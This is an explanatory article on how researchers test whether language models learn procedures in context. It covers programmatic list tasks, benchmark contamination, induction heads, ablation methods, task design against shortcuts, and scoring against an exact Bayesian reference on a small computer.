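# Measuring learned procedures in language models with in-context tasks whose answers are known

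## Stored answers and learned procedures

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its output depends on the prompt, which is the text a user supplies, and on its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Training on a very large body of text leaves particular facts and phrases in the weights, as well as procedures, which are computations that give correct answers on inputs the model has not seen. A correct answer may come from either. To find out which, researchers give models programmatic tasks, which are small tasks whose inputs and correct answers both come from a short program. For example, a model may have to decide whether a list of numbers is in order, whether it contains a 7, or which label a rule assigns to it. The program can produce as many new inputs as an experiment needs.

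### In-context learning

Take the following prompt, in which "lum" and "tev" are invented words:

```
3 8 9: lum
7 2 5: tev
1 4 6: lum
9 3 4:
```

Each of the first three lines is a demonstration, a solved example. The last line is the query, which the model must complete. A human reader soon guesses that "lum" marks lists in ascending order, and answers "tev". A language model that does the same is doing in-context learning, which means carrying out a task from examples or information in the prompt without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) drew wide attention to this ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They typically gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, between 10 and 100 demonstrations.

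One right answer is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended rule. With two equally common labels, a guesser who ignores the list is right half the time, so chance accuracy is 50%. A model could also use a shortcut, a cruder rule that fits the same demonstrations. Here, "tev if the first number is above five" fits all three and also gives "tev" for the query. A list like 2 9 5, on which the two rules disagree, exposes the shortcut, so designers of these tasks choose their lists carefully.

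*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that only asks who wrote the novel *The Eagle Has Landed*. The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to retrieve "Jack Higgins" from its weights, which is fact recall. A procedure for comparing neighbouring numbers must also be stored in the weights, but the answer "tev" for this list under this labelling is not.

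Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one it saw in training. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave a reason to suspect recognition. They found that replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random ones barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Given film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative", a model can apparently identify the task as judging sentiment and then judge as it learnt to in training, regardless of the label on each review.

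Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated recognizing a task from learning one, using 16 classification datasets. With random labels, the models could only recognize the task. With abstract labels, such as numbers or letters, and no instructions, they had to learn the mapping from the demonstrations. Even small models beat chance with random labels (the 350-million-weight GPT-3 by about 10 points, from 8 demonstrations), and larger ones did little better. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size and the number of demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT, an openly released model, were as accurate as they were with ordinary correct labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could still be a more advanced form of recognition, in which the model maps the pattern back onto concepts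 from training. The same is true of the list prompt, since any large model was trained on sorted lists, though it was not trained on "lum" and must connect the two.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

Many claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. The training data may contain those questions or very similar ones. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes test-data contamination, where test items or near copies appear in training, from task contamination, where training contains many examples of the same kind of task. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may need to reason to solve a fourth, but after ten thousand it may only need to complete a familiar pattern to solve the next one.

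Because the developers of the model Olmo 3 publish its training data, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, could look for such items directly. They searched a 1% sample of the general text and all the data for the later stages of training. For every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, they found at least one training item that posed an equivalent problem or supplied the key to solving it. They found such items for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems. At least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared in the data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since corrected. Developers filter their data, but the best standard filter that Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced removed only 6.5% of the reworded duplicates.

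Fresh questions of the same kind only partly solve this problem. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and just as much on the other half. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed about the same, but this is weak evidence because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it before this training. Similarly, a high score on new lists rules out stored answers but doesn't show which other inputs the procedure works on. This is why researchers are interested in length generalisation, which means staying correct on inputs longer than any in training.

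Even with clean data, most tasks draw on both the weights and the prompt. Jin and colleagues note that any task in natural language needs word meanings from the weights, and that every task needs the model to process its instructions. If the prompt includes a passage that names Jack Higgins as the author, a correct answer may come from the passage or from memory, and it scores the same either way. An experimenter can put a made-up author in the passage, so that the answer scored as correct can come only from the prompt, but then the stored fact interferes. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that models follow the prompt less often the more firmly training has fixed the fact. For a Llama model, the rate fell from 0.846 for weakly learnt facts to 0.538 for strongly learnt ones. A low score on such a test could mean that the model can't use the passage, or only that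 it answered from memory instead.

Arbitrary lists mostly avoid the problem of stored answers. There are 10^20 lists of ten numbers between 0 and 99, and no training corpus contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Lists of three digits may not avoid it, because there are only a thousand. Invented labels help for the same reason, but imperfectly. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" is associated with "negative", so they reassigned their abstract labels at random for every prompt.

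### The parts of a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its results to what is already there, so that every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as the channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. If h stands for the running vectors that enter a layer, the layer performs two additions (leaving aside some rescaling):

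h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is its feed-forward part.

An attention head uses learned matrices to turn the running vector at each position into three shorter vectors: a query and a key, which determine where the head takes information from, and a value, which contains that information. (The query vector is unrelated to the query that ends a prompt.) To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at the same position and at every earlier one. The product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head divides these products by √d, where d is the number of entries in each query or key, and converts them into positive weights that sum to 1. It then multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, applies one more matrix, and adds the output to the running vector.

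The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only attention moves information between positions, so for the model to compare the 9 with the 3 in the list prompt, some attention head must bring information about one to the position of the other. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

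Barez and colleagues describe a tendency for feed-forward layers to handle stored facts and for attention to handle the prompt, but the division is rough. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) recounts work by Li and colleagues on attention heads that favour the prompt and others that favour memory. Heads could switch roles after a slight change in how strongly prompt and memory conflicted.

### Induction heads

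The simplest known mechanism for in-context learning is the induction head. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Given the tokens A B C A B, it raises the score of C. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies these heads at length.

The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about B. In the later layer, the induction head at the second B forms a query that matches keys containing information about B. The head therefore attends to C, and C's value vector carries its identity forward to the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because the token to be copied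 and the later token that should trigger the copying initially share no information.

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score. Because this rule works for any pair of tokens, the head is running a small algorithm rather than looking up common word pairs. Literal copying would still fail on the list prompt, where 9 3 4 has no earlier copy. Olsson and colleagues conjectured that large models contain a looser version that matches similar tokens, and that this version accounts for most in-context learning.

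### Scoring, pruning and tracing

The simplest way to study a procedure is to run the model on many inputs, measure how often its answers match the program's, and compare that rate with chance accuracy. Two procedures that give the same answers get the same score, so researchers have to intervene in the network to tell them apart.

Pruning removes weights, connections or components from a trained network, and sparsity is the fraction of its weights that are zero. Jin and colleagues used two pruning methods, SparseGPT and Wanda, which remove weights without lengthy retraining while changing each layer's output as little as possible on a small sample of text. If one ability survives at a sparsity that ruins another, the two depend on the weights differently. In OPT and LLaMA models, Jin and colleagues found that fact recall failed at a much lower sparsity than in-context learning did.

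Tracing looks for a finer unit called a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one task. Its basic tool is ablation, which switches a component off. The simplest way is to set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that later layers may never normally receive. Mean-ablation instead fixes the output at its average over a set of prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that this deletes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant. For example, mean-ablating a head over a thousand list prompts removes the information it contributes about the particular list but keeps what it contributes about the layout.

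Activation patching is more selective. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one value with its saved counterpart. If the score of "Paris" rises and that of "Rome" falls, the patched component carries information about the landmark. The experiment does not identify components that handle English or the form of the sentence, because the two prompts share both.

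A circuit is sufficient if it does the task with everything else ablated, and necessary if ablating it breaks the task. Neither property implies the other. If two heads feed a third component that needs both, ablating either head breaks the task, but neither head is sufficient alone. If the third component needs only one of them, ablating either head alone changes nothing, and a careless experimenter will wrongly dismiss both. Real networks contain such backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case where the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance.

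Whether induction heads count as necessary depends heavily on the task and the score. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on synthetic token sequences, zeroing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads did little harm.

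Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a different result on natural-language tasks in 12 models. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the demonstrations. To identify function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled labels, and measured how much this restored the correct answer. Mean-ablating function-vector heads cut accuracy sharply. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy no more than ablating random heads, as long as the top function-vector heads were left intact.

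Much of the disagreement between Yin and Steinhardt and Olsson and colleagues comes from their different measures. Olsson and colleagues scored how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, whereas Yin and Steinhardt scored answers to a query after ten demonstrations. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads still mattered more in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that some induction heads copy single tokens and others copy whole words or concepts. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. Literal induction is therefore well supported as the mechanism for exact copying, but not as the general mechanism for learning a task from demonstrations.

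### Pretrained models and models trained on the task

Experiments also differ in whether the model was trained on the task. The models in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* were pretrained on general text and received the synthetic sequences only in the prompt. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a small network trained on the task itself. The network had two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward parts, and it was trained to predict the label of a final item from the item–label pairs before it.

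Both count as in-context learning, because the weights stay fixed while the network processes the prompt. The small network, however, was trained on exactly this family of tasks. Its success shows that a transformer can learn the procedure, but not whether one would learn it from ordinary text. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that most work of this kind uses transformers with fewer than six layers, and that its conclusions may not carry over to larger ones. With a small network, the experimenter controls every training example. Pretrained models are closer to those that people use, but few developers publish the full training data, so an experimenter can seldom check whether a model was trained on something very like the task.

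## Building a task: sorted lists and item detection

How much a score on a list task means depends largely on how the program draws its lists, as two very simple tasks show. In the sorting task, the model decides whether four numbers are in ascending order, and in item detection, it decides whether a list of four numbers contains a particular number. Jin and colleagues used the sorting task in their pruning experiments, with whole numbers from −10 to 10. They also used a task close to item detection, in which the model decides whether the list contains an even number.

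### Is the list sorted?

Four different numbers can be arranged in 24 orders, only one of which is ascending. About 4% of such lists drawn at random are therefore sorted, so a model that always answers "unsorted" scores 96%. Jin and colleagues' program allows repeated numbers and counts ties as sorted, which raises the share of sorted lists to 5.5%. Drawing sorted and unsorted lists separately, and using equal numbers of each, lowers the score for a constant answer to 50%.

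Shortcuts can still score well when the classes are balanced. The rule "sorted if the last number is larger than the first" is right about every sorted list. Of the 24 orders, 12 end on a larger number than they begin with, and one of those is the sorted order, so the rule wrongly accepts 11 of the 23 unsorted orders and rejects the other 12. It scores (1 + 12/23)/2, or about 76%, with a single comparison. The rule "sorted if the list begins with a minus sign" scores 74% without comparing any numbers, because a sorted list begins with its smallest number, which is usually negative in this range.

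Hard negatives, wrong cases built to resemble right ones, close most of this gap. The program takes a sorted list, such as 2 5 6 9, and swaps one pair of neighbours, which gives 5 2 6 9, 2 6 5 9 or 2 5 9 6. The last number is still larger than the first in all three, so the first shortcut accepts every list and its accuracy drops to 50%. The swapped lists also contain the same numbers as the sorted ones, so knowing which numbers are present doesn't help.

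| Rule for answering "sorted" | Score with random unsorted lists | Score with one pair of neighbours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Last number larger than first | 76% | 50% |
| First number negative | 74% | 55% |
| Second number larger than first | 76% | 67% |
| First three numbers in order | 93% | 83% |

A swapped list has exactly one pair of neighbours out of order. Each of the three comparisons therefore detects a third of the unsorted lists and adds 16.7 points to the score, so a model must make all three to reach 100%. A model could score 83% by always ignoring one pair, or by checking every pair and sometimes misreading a number. Grouping the errors by the position of the swap would distinguish these two cases. Testing some thoroughly scrambled lists would also be useful, because a model that misses a single swap may still recognise that they are unsorted.

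The model can also write out the sorted list. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) uses lists of two to five numbers and counts only exact matches. A random ordering is correct half the time with two numbers, but only once in 120 with five. *BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of program-generated reasoning problems, checks that no number in the sorted list exceeds the next and that the list contains exactly the numbers in the input. Without the second check, "1 1 1 1" would pass for every list. One slip makes a whole written answer wrong, however, and a list is harder to trace through a network than a one-word label, which the model produces in one or two steps.

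### Does the list contain a 7?

If each of four positions holds any of the 21 values with equal probability, the chance that a list contains a 7 is

1 − (20/21)⁴ ≈ 17.7%

and a model that always answers "no" scores 82%. The even-number task is lopsided the other way. Eleven of the 21 values are even, only 5% of lists have no even number, and "yes" scores 95%.

To balance item detection, the program can put a single 7 in half of the lists and leave it out of the others. The position of the 7 has to vary, because if it always came last, a model could ignore the first three numbers and still score 100%. With a random position, a model that checks only one place scores 62.5%, and each additional place it checks adds 12.5 points.

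The hard negatives here are lists that contain −7 but not 7. A rule that checks for the digit 7 and ignores the minus sign fails only on these lists, which make up about 19% of lists drawn at random without a 7. The rule therefore scores 91%, which could easily be mistaken for near-mastery. If every negative list contains −7, the rule scores 50%.

*On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested instruction-tuned models, which have extra training to follow requests, on whether an item belonged to a very small set written out in the prompt. Their answers were sensitive to features of the prompt, the order of the elements and how closely the elements were related in meaning, none of which affects whether an item belongs to a set. A score from one wording and one kind of item may therefore not hold for another, even on a task this small.

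### Labels, demonstrations and tokens

The demonstrations can bias a model too. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often in the prompt or near the end of it, and words common in the training data. In one case, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative when three quarters of the demonstrations were positive but the last was negative.

Jin and colleagues put 16 positive and 16 negative demonstrations in every prompt. Tossing a coin for each label would produce that split in only 14% of prompts. Shuffling the demonstrations stops their order from favouring one label across the test. The program must also choose the query's label independently. If it balanced the demonstrations and the query together, the rarer label in the demonstrations would be the correct answer.

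A model also favors some answers before it has seen any demonstrations. Jin and colleagues measured this with prompts like "[1, 0, 3, -5]=", recording which label the model gave the higher probability and then how often its answer with demonstrations differed. *Towards Informative Few-Shot Prompt with Maximum Information Gain for In-Context Learning* (2023) estimates the same kind of bias by filling the prompt template with content-free strings such as "N/A". It then divides each label's probability for a real query by its probability for those strings. Suppose "lum" and "tev" have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 with the content-free strings, and 0.6 and 0.4 with a real query. After division and rescaling, the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.61, so the answer changes from "lum" to "tev".

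On a balanced test, a model that always answers with the same label scores 50%, even if its probabilities distinguish sorted lists from unsorted ones. For example, it might give "lum" a higher probability for every sorted list than for any unsorted one and still answer "tev" every time. Guessing between the two labels also gives about 50%, but a model that is free to write anything may produce neither label and score lower.

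Models also tokenize numbers differently. Jin and colleagues note that the LLaMA models treat every digit as a separate token. The OPT models merge common character sequences into single tokens. A LLaMA model therefore receives 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, and must use the number of digits to rank 10 above 9. Only two integers from −10 to 10 have two digits, but nine in ten from 0 to 99 do. Two models given the same list may thus face slightly different tasks. Labels can also be split. If −1 becomes a minus sign and a 1, the model chooses between 1 and −1 with the first token it writes.

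### How many lists are enough

If a model answers correctly with probability p, the standard error of its score over n independent instances is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model guessing between two labels on the 2,048 instances that Jin and colleagues used, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so its score will usually fall between 48% and 52%. With 100 instances the standard error is 5 points, and a score of 58% would be weak evidence that the model was doing better than guessing. Jin and colleagues gave each query an equal chance of either label without forcing an exact split, so even a model that always gave the same answer could score a point or so away from 50%. Pan and colleagues had a limited budget for GPT-3 and tested it on 150 examples per dataset, so the standard error on any one dataset is about 4 points before averaging.

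The formula assumes that the instances are independent. If all 2,048 queries came after the same 32 demonstrations, the score would precisely measure how well the model does with those demonstrations but would be a poor guide to how well it does with others. Drawing new demonstrations for each query avoids this problem.

There are only 21⁴ = 194,481 lists of four numbers in this range, and a large training corpus probably contains many of them. But the full prompt is effectively unique, since there are more than 10¹⁵⁰ ways to choose 16 sorted lists, 16 unsorted ones and a query. Repetition inside the prompt is a more practical worry, because an induction head could answer a repeated query by copying its earlier label. A sorted query duplicates one of the 16 sorted demonstrations in about one in 660 prompts. If the lists were instead three different digits from 0 to 9, there would be only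 120 sorted lists, and this would happen in about one in eight prompts. The program should reject these duplicates.

Generated lists also avoid a problem with ordinary datasets, which a model may have memorised during training. Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues (2024) found in *Memorization in In-Context Learning* that prompts with demonstrations usually bring out more memorised training data than prompts without them. The demonstrations' texts had more effect than their labels. Demonstrations improved performance when the memorisation they brought out was high, at about 40%, so some of their apparent benefit may come from helping the model recall training data.

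The strongest protection against memorized answers is to use a new rule for every prompt. If the target is 7 in one prompt and −2 in the next, the list 7 3 1 0 has no fixed label that a model could have memorized. Jin and colleagues likewise drew a new random classifier for each prompt.

### Recognising a task and learning one

Even when every list is new, the rule may be one that the model already knows. Pan and colleagues' distinction between task recognition and task learning has a formal version. A model that only recognises the task uses the demonstrations' inputs and labels but not which label belongs to which input:

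p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Here x is the query, y is a possible answer, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the demonstrations' inputs and labels. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would make no difference to such a model.

If the labels are "sorted" and "unsorted", the model may only need to recognize the task. If they are "lum" and "tev", it must at least find out which label means sorted, which is one bit of information. In item detection, finding a target that could be any of 21 numbers takes another 4.4 bits. Shuffling the example labels is also a useful control. When the labels are invented and the program assigns them afresh in each prompt, shuffling should bring accuracy down to 50%. If it doesn't, something else in the prompt is revealing the answer.

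Changing which order counts as correct can make the sorting task less familiar without adding comparisons. For example, the rule could be that the third number is smallest, followed by the first, the fourth and the second, as in 5 9 2 7. Checking this takes three comparisons, just as checking ascending order does, but the pattern has no common name. If a model did well on ascending order and badly on the other 23 possible orders of four numbers, much of its success would probably be due to recognizing a familiar pattern. Success on all 24 would be better evidence of learning, though a model might still manage it by internally rearranging the list and checking whether the result is ascending.

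A model's training data affects which of the two it does. Mao and colleagues describe work by Raventós and colleagues, who trained transformers on linear functions and then gave them examples of a function in the prompt. Models trained on a small set of functions behaved as though they were choosing among the ones they had seen. Models trained on a larger set behaved like least squares, a standard method that fits a line to any such data. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognition and learning compete during a language model's training, and that in-context learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

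Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities in separate attention heads, in pretrained models with 3 to 34 billion weights. They defined recognition more narrowly, as identifying the set of possible labels. In the list prompt, a recognition head would raise the scores of both "lum" and "tev" relative to other words, and a learning head would raise the score of the correct label relative to the other label. They looked for recognition heads by measuring how much of each head's output lay in the directions the model uses to score the labels, and for learning heads by measuring how much that part of the output favoured the correct label.

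The heads that behaved most like induction heads were mostly recognition heads. The top 10% by induction behavior ranked, on average, at about the top 20% for recognition but only around the middle for learning. Recognition would be enough to limit a model's answers to "lum" and "tev", but a model capable of only that would still score 50%.

### When the demonstrations fit two rules

A model that learns from its demonstrations may still learn the wrong rule, because a few examples often fit several rules. Random unsorted lists make it easy to rule out the rule "last larger than first". Each list has an 11 in 23 chance of contradicting that rule, so the chance that every list fits it is 14% with three lists and about 3 in 100,000 with 16.

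Swapped lists rule out this shortcut, but other shortcuts can still fit the demonstrations. In 56% of prompts with four unsorted demonstrations, each with one randomly chosen pair swapped, at least one of the three possible swaps never appears, so a rule that ignores that pair fits the demonstrations as well as the intended rule does. With 16 unsorted demonstrations, this happens in only 0.5% of prompts.

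Examples narrow down the possible targets faster in item detection. If the first positive list contains the target, 7, and three other numbers, all four are candidates. Each of the other three has a 14% chance of also appearing in the next positive list, and a 2% chance of appearing in the next two.

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, studied which rule a model follows when the demonstrations support two rules equally. In one example, the demonstrations labelled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so either sentiment or topic could explain the labels. The queries were reviews on which the two rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Each answer matches only one of the rules, so the share that matches the sentiment rule directly measures the model's preference, and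 50% means that it has none.

Si and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-3 on 1,200 queries, giving them 16 demonstrations at a time. Both versions were much more likely to use sentiment than features like length or punctuation. On pairs of sentences, the original GPT-3 tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the instruction-tuned version used the meaning. Averaged over all the datasets, the instruction-tuned version followed the alternative rule instead of the dataset's standard one on 30.5% of queries.

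Adding demonstrations that fitted only the alternative rule raised this figure to 51.6%. The model preferred the standard rule so strongly that it still followed it about half the time, even though the prompt now contradicted it. Adding a templated explanation to each demonstration worked better, at 64.3%. A low score on an unusual list rule could likewise mean that the model prefers a more familiar rule, rather than that it cannot compute the intended one.

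### Random functions and random languages

Researchers generated tasks like these before they looked for the circuits behind them. Mao and colleagues trace one line of this research to Garg and colleagues, who in 2022 trained transformers to infer functions from examples in the prompt, including linear functions, decision trees and small neural networks. The transformers could approximate new functions in context, as long as training had included functions of the same class.

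Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a task closer to ordinary text, where a model has to continue a sequence and not just attach a label. *In-Context Language Learning* therefore uses formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Such a language can be defined by a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a symbol, and following the arrows spells out a string. Item detection needs two states, "7 not seen yet" and "7 seen". The sorted-list check needs a state for each possible last number and one for failure.

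Akyürek and colleagues generated automata at random, with 4 to 12 states before simplification, 4 to 18 symbols and up to four usable arrows out of each state. They trained small models from scratch to predict every next symbol in prompts that each contained 10 to 20 strings from a single automaton, then tested them on automata that had not appeared in training. A prediction counted as correct if the automaton allowed that symbol next. Some states allow one symbol and others four, so chance accuracy varied from state to state.

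Transformers did better than the recurrent and convolutional networks that Akyürek and colleagues compared them with, but they did not seem to reconstruct the automaton. Some of their heads attended to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols, which is a longer-range version of an induction head. The predictions of a 12-layer transformer were also closer to those of a simple program that counts three-symbol sequences (a distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36), on a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap. Counting is a fairly good shortcut here, so a high score on new languages did not show that the models had inferred the rules that generated them.

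Later work has used random languages to study other questions. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares learning from the prompt with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights. It uses languages with nested structure, more like that of natural sentences. Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, asked when a model has to work out something new from its prompt. They trained networks on a mixture of four kinds of sequence: memorised strings; strings from a small fixed set of automata, which the network has to recognise; strings from a new automaton each time, which it has to learn; and random symbols.

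Prediction error was highest for random symbols, where there is nothing to learn, so it did not pick out the new automata. Herrmann and colleagues added a layer that compressed the network's internal state, and measured how poorly earlier compressed states predicted the next one. This measure was high only for the new automata, and among them it tended to rise with the number of bits needed to describe the automaton, with a correlation of 0.37 after allowing for prediction error. By their formula, an automaton with eight states, 20 arrows and eight of 18 possible symbols takes about 195 bits to describe, compared with 4.4 bits for the target in item detection.

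## Scoring models against an exact Bayesian answer

A few demonstrations often fit several rules, so a model can answer a query correctly without having inferred the right one. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) therefore examined both the answer a model chooses and the probability it assigns to each possible answer. They tested pretrained models and presented the tasks only in the prompt.

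They compared these probabilities with the results of Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior that gives every possible rule a weight before any evidence is seen. Each demonstration eliminates the rules that contradict it, and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 gives the posterior. This requires a list of every possible rule, which nobody can write for most tasks. Ozelim and Zenil's benchmark, F-ICL, makes such a list possible by taking its rules from a very small computer.

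### Every short program on a small machine

The computer, called F, has a tape of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. It has five instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | Move the head one cell left |
| `>` | Move the head one cell right |
| `+` | Flip the bit under the head |
| `[` | If the bit is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the bit is 1, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

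The input begins at the head's starting cell and runs to the right, and all other cells hold 0. When the program ends, its output is the string of bits in the cells the head visited. For example, `>+<` turns 10 into 11, because the head moves right, flips the 0 and moves back.

The brackets make loops, and with unlimited time and tape F could run any computer program. Ozelim and Zenil limited it to 1,024 steps and 128 tape cells. They ran every program of up to 13 instructions with matching brackets, about 86 million in all, on short inputs.

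Their prior gives shorter programs more weight. A program of L instructions has a description length of

ℓ(L) = ⌈(L + 1) log₂ 6⌉ bits

and a weight of 2^(−ℓ(L)). The 6 counts the five instructions and a symbol that marks the end of the program. Programs of one, two, three and four instructions take 6, 8, 11 and 13 bits, so each extra instruction divides the weight by four or eight. If E stands for the demonstrations, the posterior probability that the output for a query x is s is

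P(s | x, E) = (total weight of programs that fit E and turn x into s) / (total weight of programs that fit E)

Suppose that only four programs were possible and that the query was 10:

| Program | Bits | Relative weight | Output for 0 | Output for 11 | Output for 10 (the query) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `>` | 6 | 32 | 00 | 11 | 10 |
| `++` | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `[>]` | 11 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 10 |
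| `[<]` | 11 | 1 | 0 | 01 | 01 |

In this example, the hidden program is `[>]`, which moves right until it reaches a 0. With no demonstrations, the correct answer, 10, has a probability of 33/42, or 79%, but nearly all of that probability comes from the wrong program, `>`.

The demonstration 0 → 0 eliminates `>` and leaves weights of 8, 1 and 1. The probability of the right answer, 10, falls to 10%, and the probability of the wrong answer, 1, rises to 80%. A second demonstration, 11 → 110, eliminates everything except `[>]`, and 10 becomes certain. A perfect Bayesian would therefore answer correctly with no demonstrations, incorrectly after one and correctly after two.

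Because blank cells hold 0, F produces zeros more easily than ones. Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by running each program in two equally weighted modes, one of which swaps 0s and 1s in the input and output. They also paired every task with a copy in which all the bits are flipped.

### Two tasks and a score

In the induction task, the prompt shows up to eight input–output pairs from a hidden program and asks for the output for another input. The experimenters repeat this query after each new pair. In the continuation task, the prompt gives an input and reveals the program's output one bit at a time, and the model gives probabilities for 0, 1 and the end of the output. With the four programs above, if the output for input 10 starts with 1, the next bit is 0 with probability 33/41 and the output ends there with probability 8/41. The continuation prior also gives less weight to programs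 that run longer.

The models were given 120 induction tasks and 300 continuation tasks, counting twins. For induction, Ozelim and Zenil used a posterior over programs of up to six instructions. Extending the posterior to programs of up to 13 instructions left the most probable answer unchanged in 98% of cases.

To compare a model's probabilities p with the reference probabilities q, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

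JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities is 0 bits when they are identical and 1 bit when they have no overlap. In the example above, the reference probabilities after one demonstration are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A model that gave the most probable answer a probability of 1 would choose the same answer as the reference, but the divergence would still be 0.11 bits.

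The anchored score puts this divergence on a scale with three fixed points. The worst possible predictor scores 0, random keystrokes score 0.5, and the reference scores 1. Random keystrokes means giving 0, 1 and the end a probability of one third each at every step. If D is a model's average divergence, K that of random keystrokes and W that of the worst predictor, the score is

1 − D/(2K) if D ≤ K

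(W − D)/(2(W − K)) if D > K

For example, with K = 0.2 and W = 0.6, a divergence of 0.1 scores 0.75 and a divergence of 0.4 scores 0.25. The overall score is the average of the two task scores.

Ozelim and Zenil first checked that this kind of comparison exposes shortcuts. On tasks drawn from the prior, they measured how much higher each predictor's loss was than that of the exact Bayesian reference, where loss is −log₂ of the probability given to the correct answer. After 12 demonstrations, the loss of a predictor that only counted how often each output had appeared was still 2.2 bits higher than the reference's. The loss of a predictor that copied the output of the most similar input was about 13 bits higher than the reference's.

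### Accurate answers and distant probabilities

Ozelim and Zenil evaluated 105 model configurations, some of which ran the same model at different numerical precisions or through different providers. After eight demonstrations, the best configurations answered 92% of induction queries correctly, and the average was 62%. The reference reached 98% after four demonstrations and 100% after five. On the tasks it solved, the typical model needed about two and a half times as many demonstrations as the reference.

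Only 81 configurations, covering 46 models, returned usable probabilities. Of these models, 45 scored below 0.5, so their probabilities were farther from the reference than random keystrokes. The exception, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.51 at full precision. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86% of queries correctly but scored only 0.33. Across models, Ozelim and Zenil found no significant correlation between accuracy and the anchored score.

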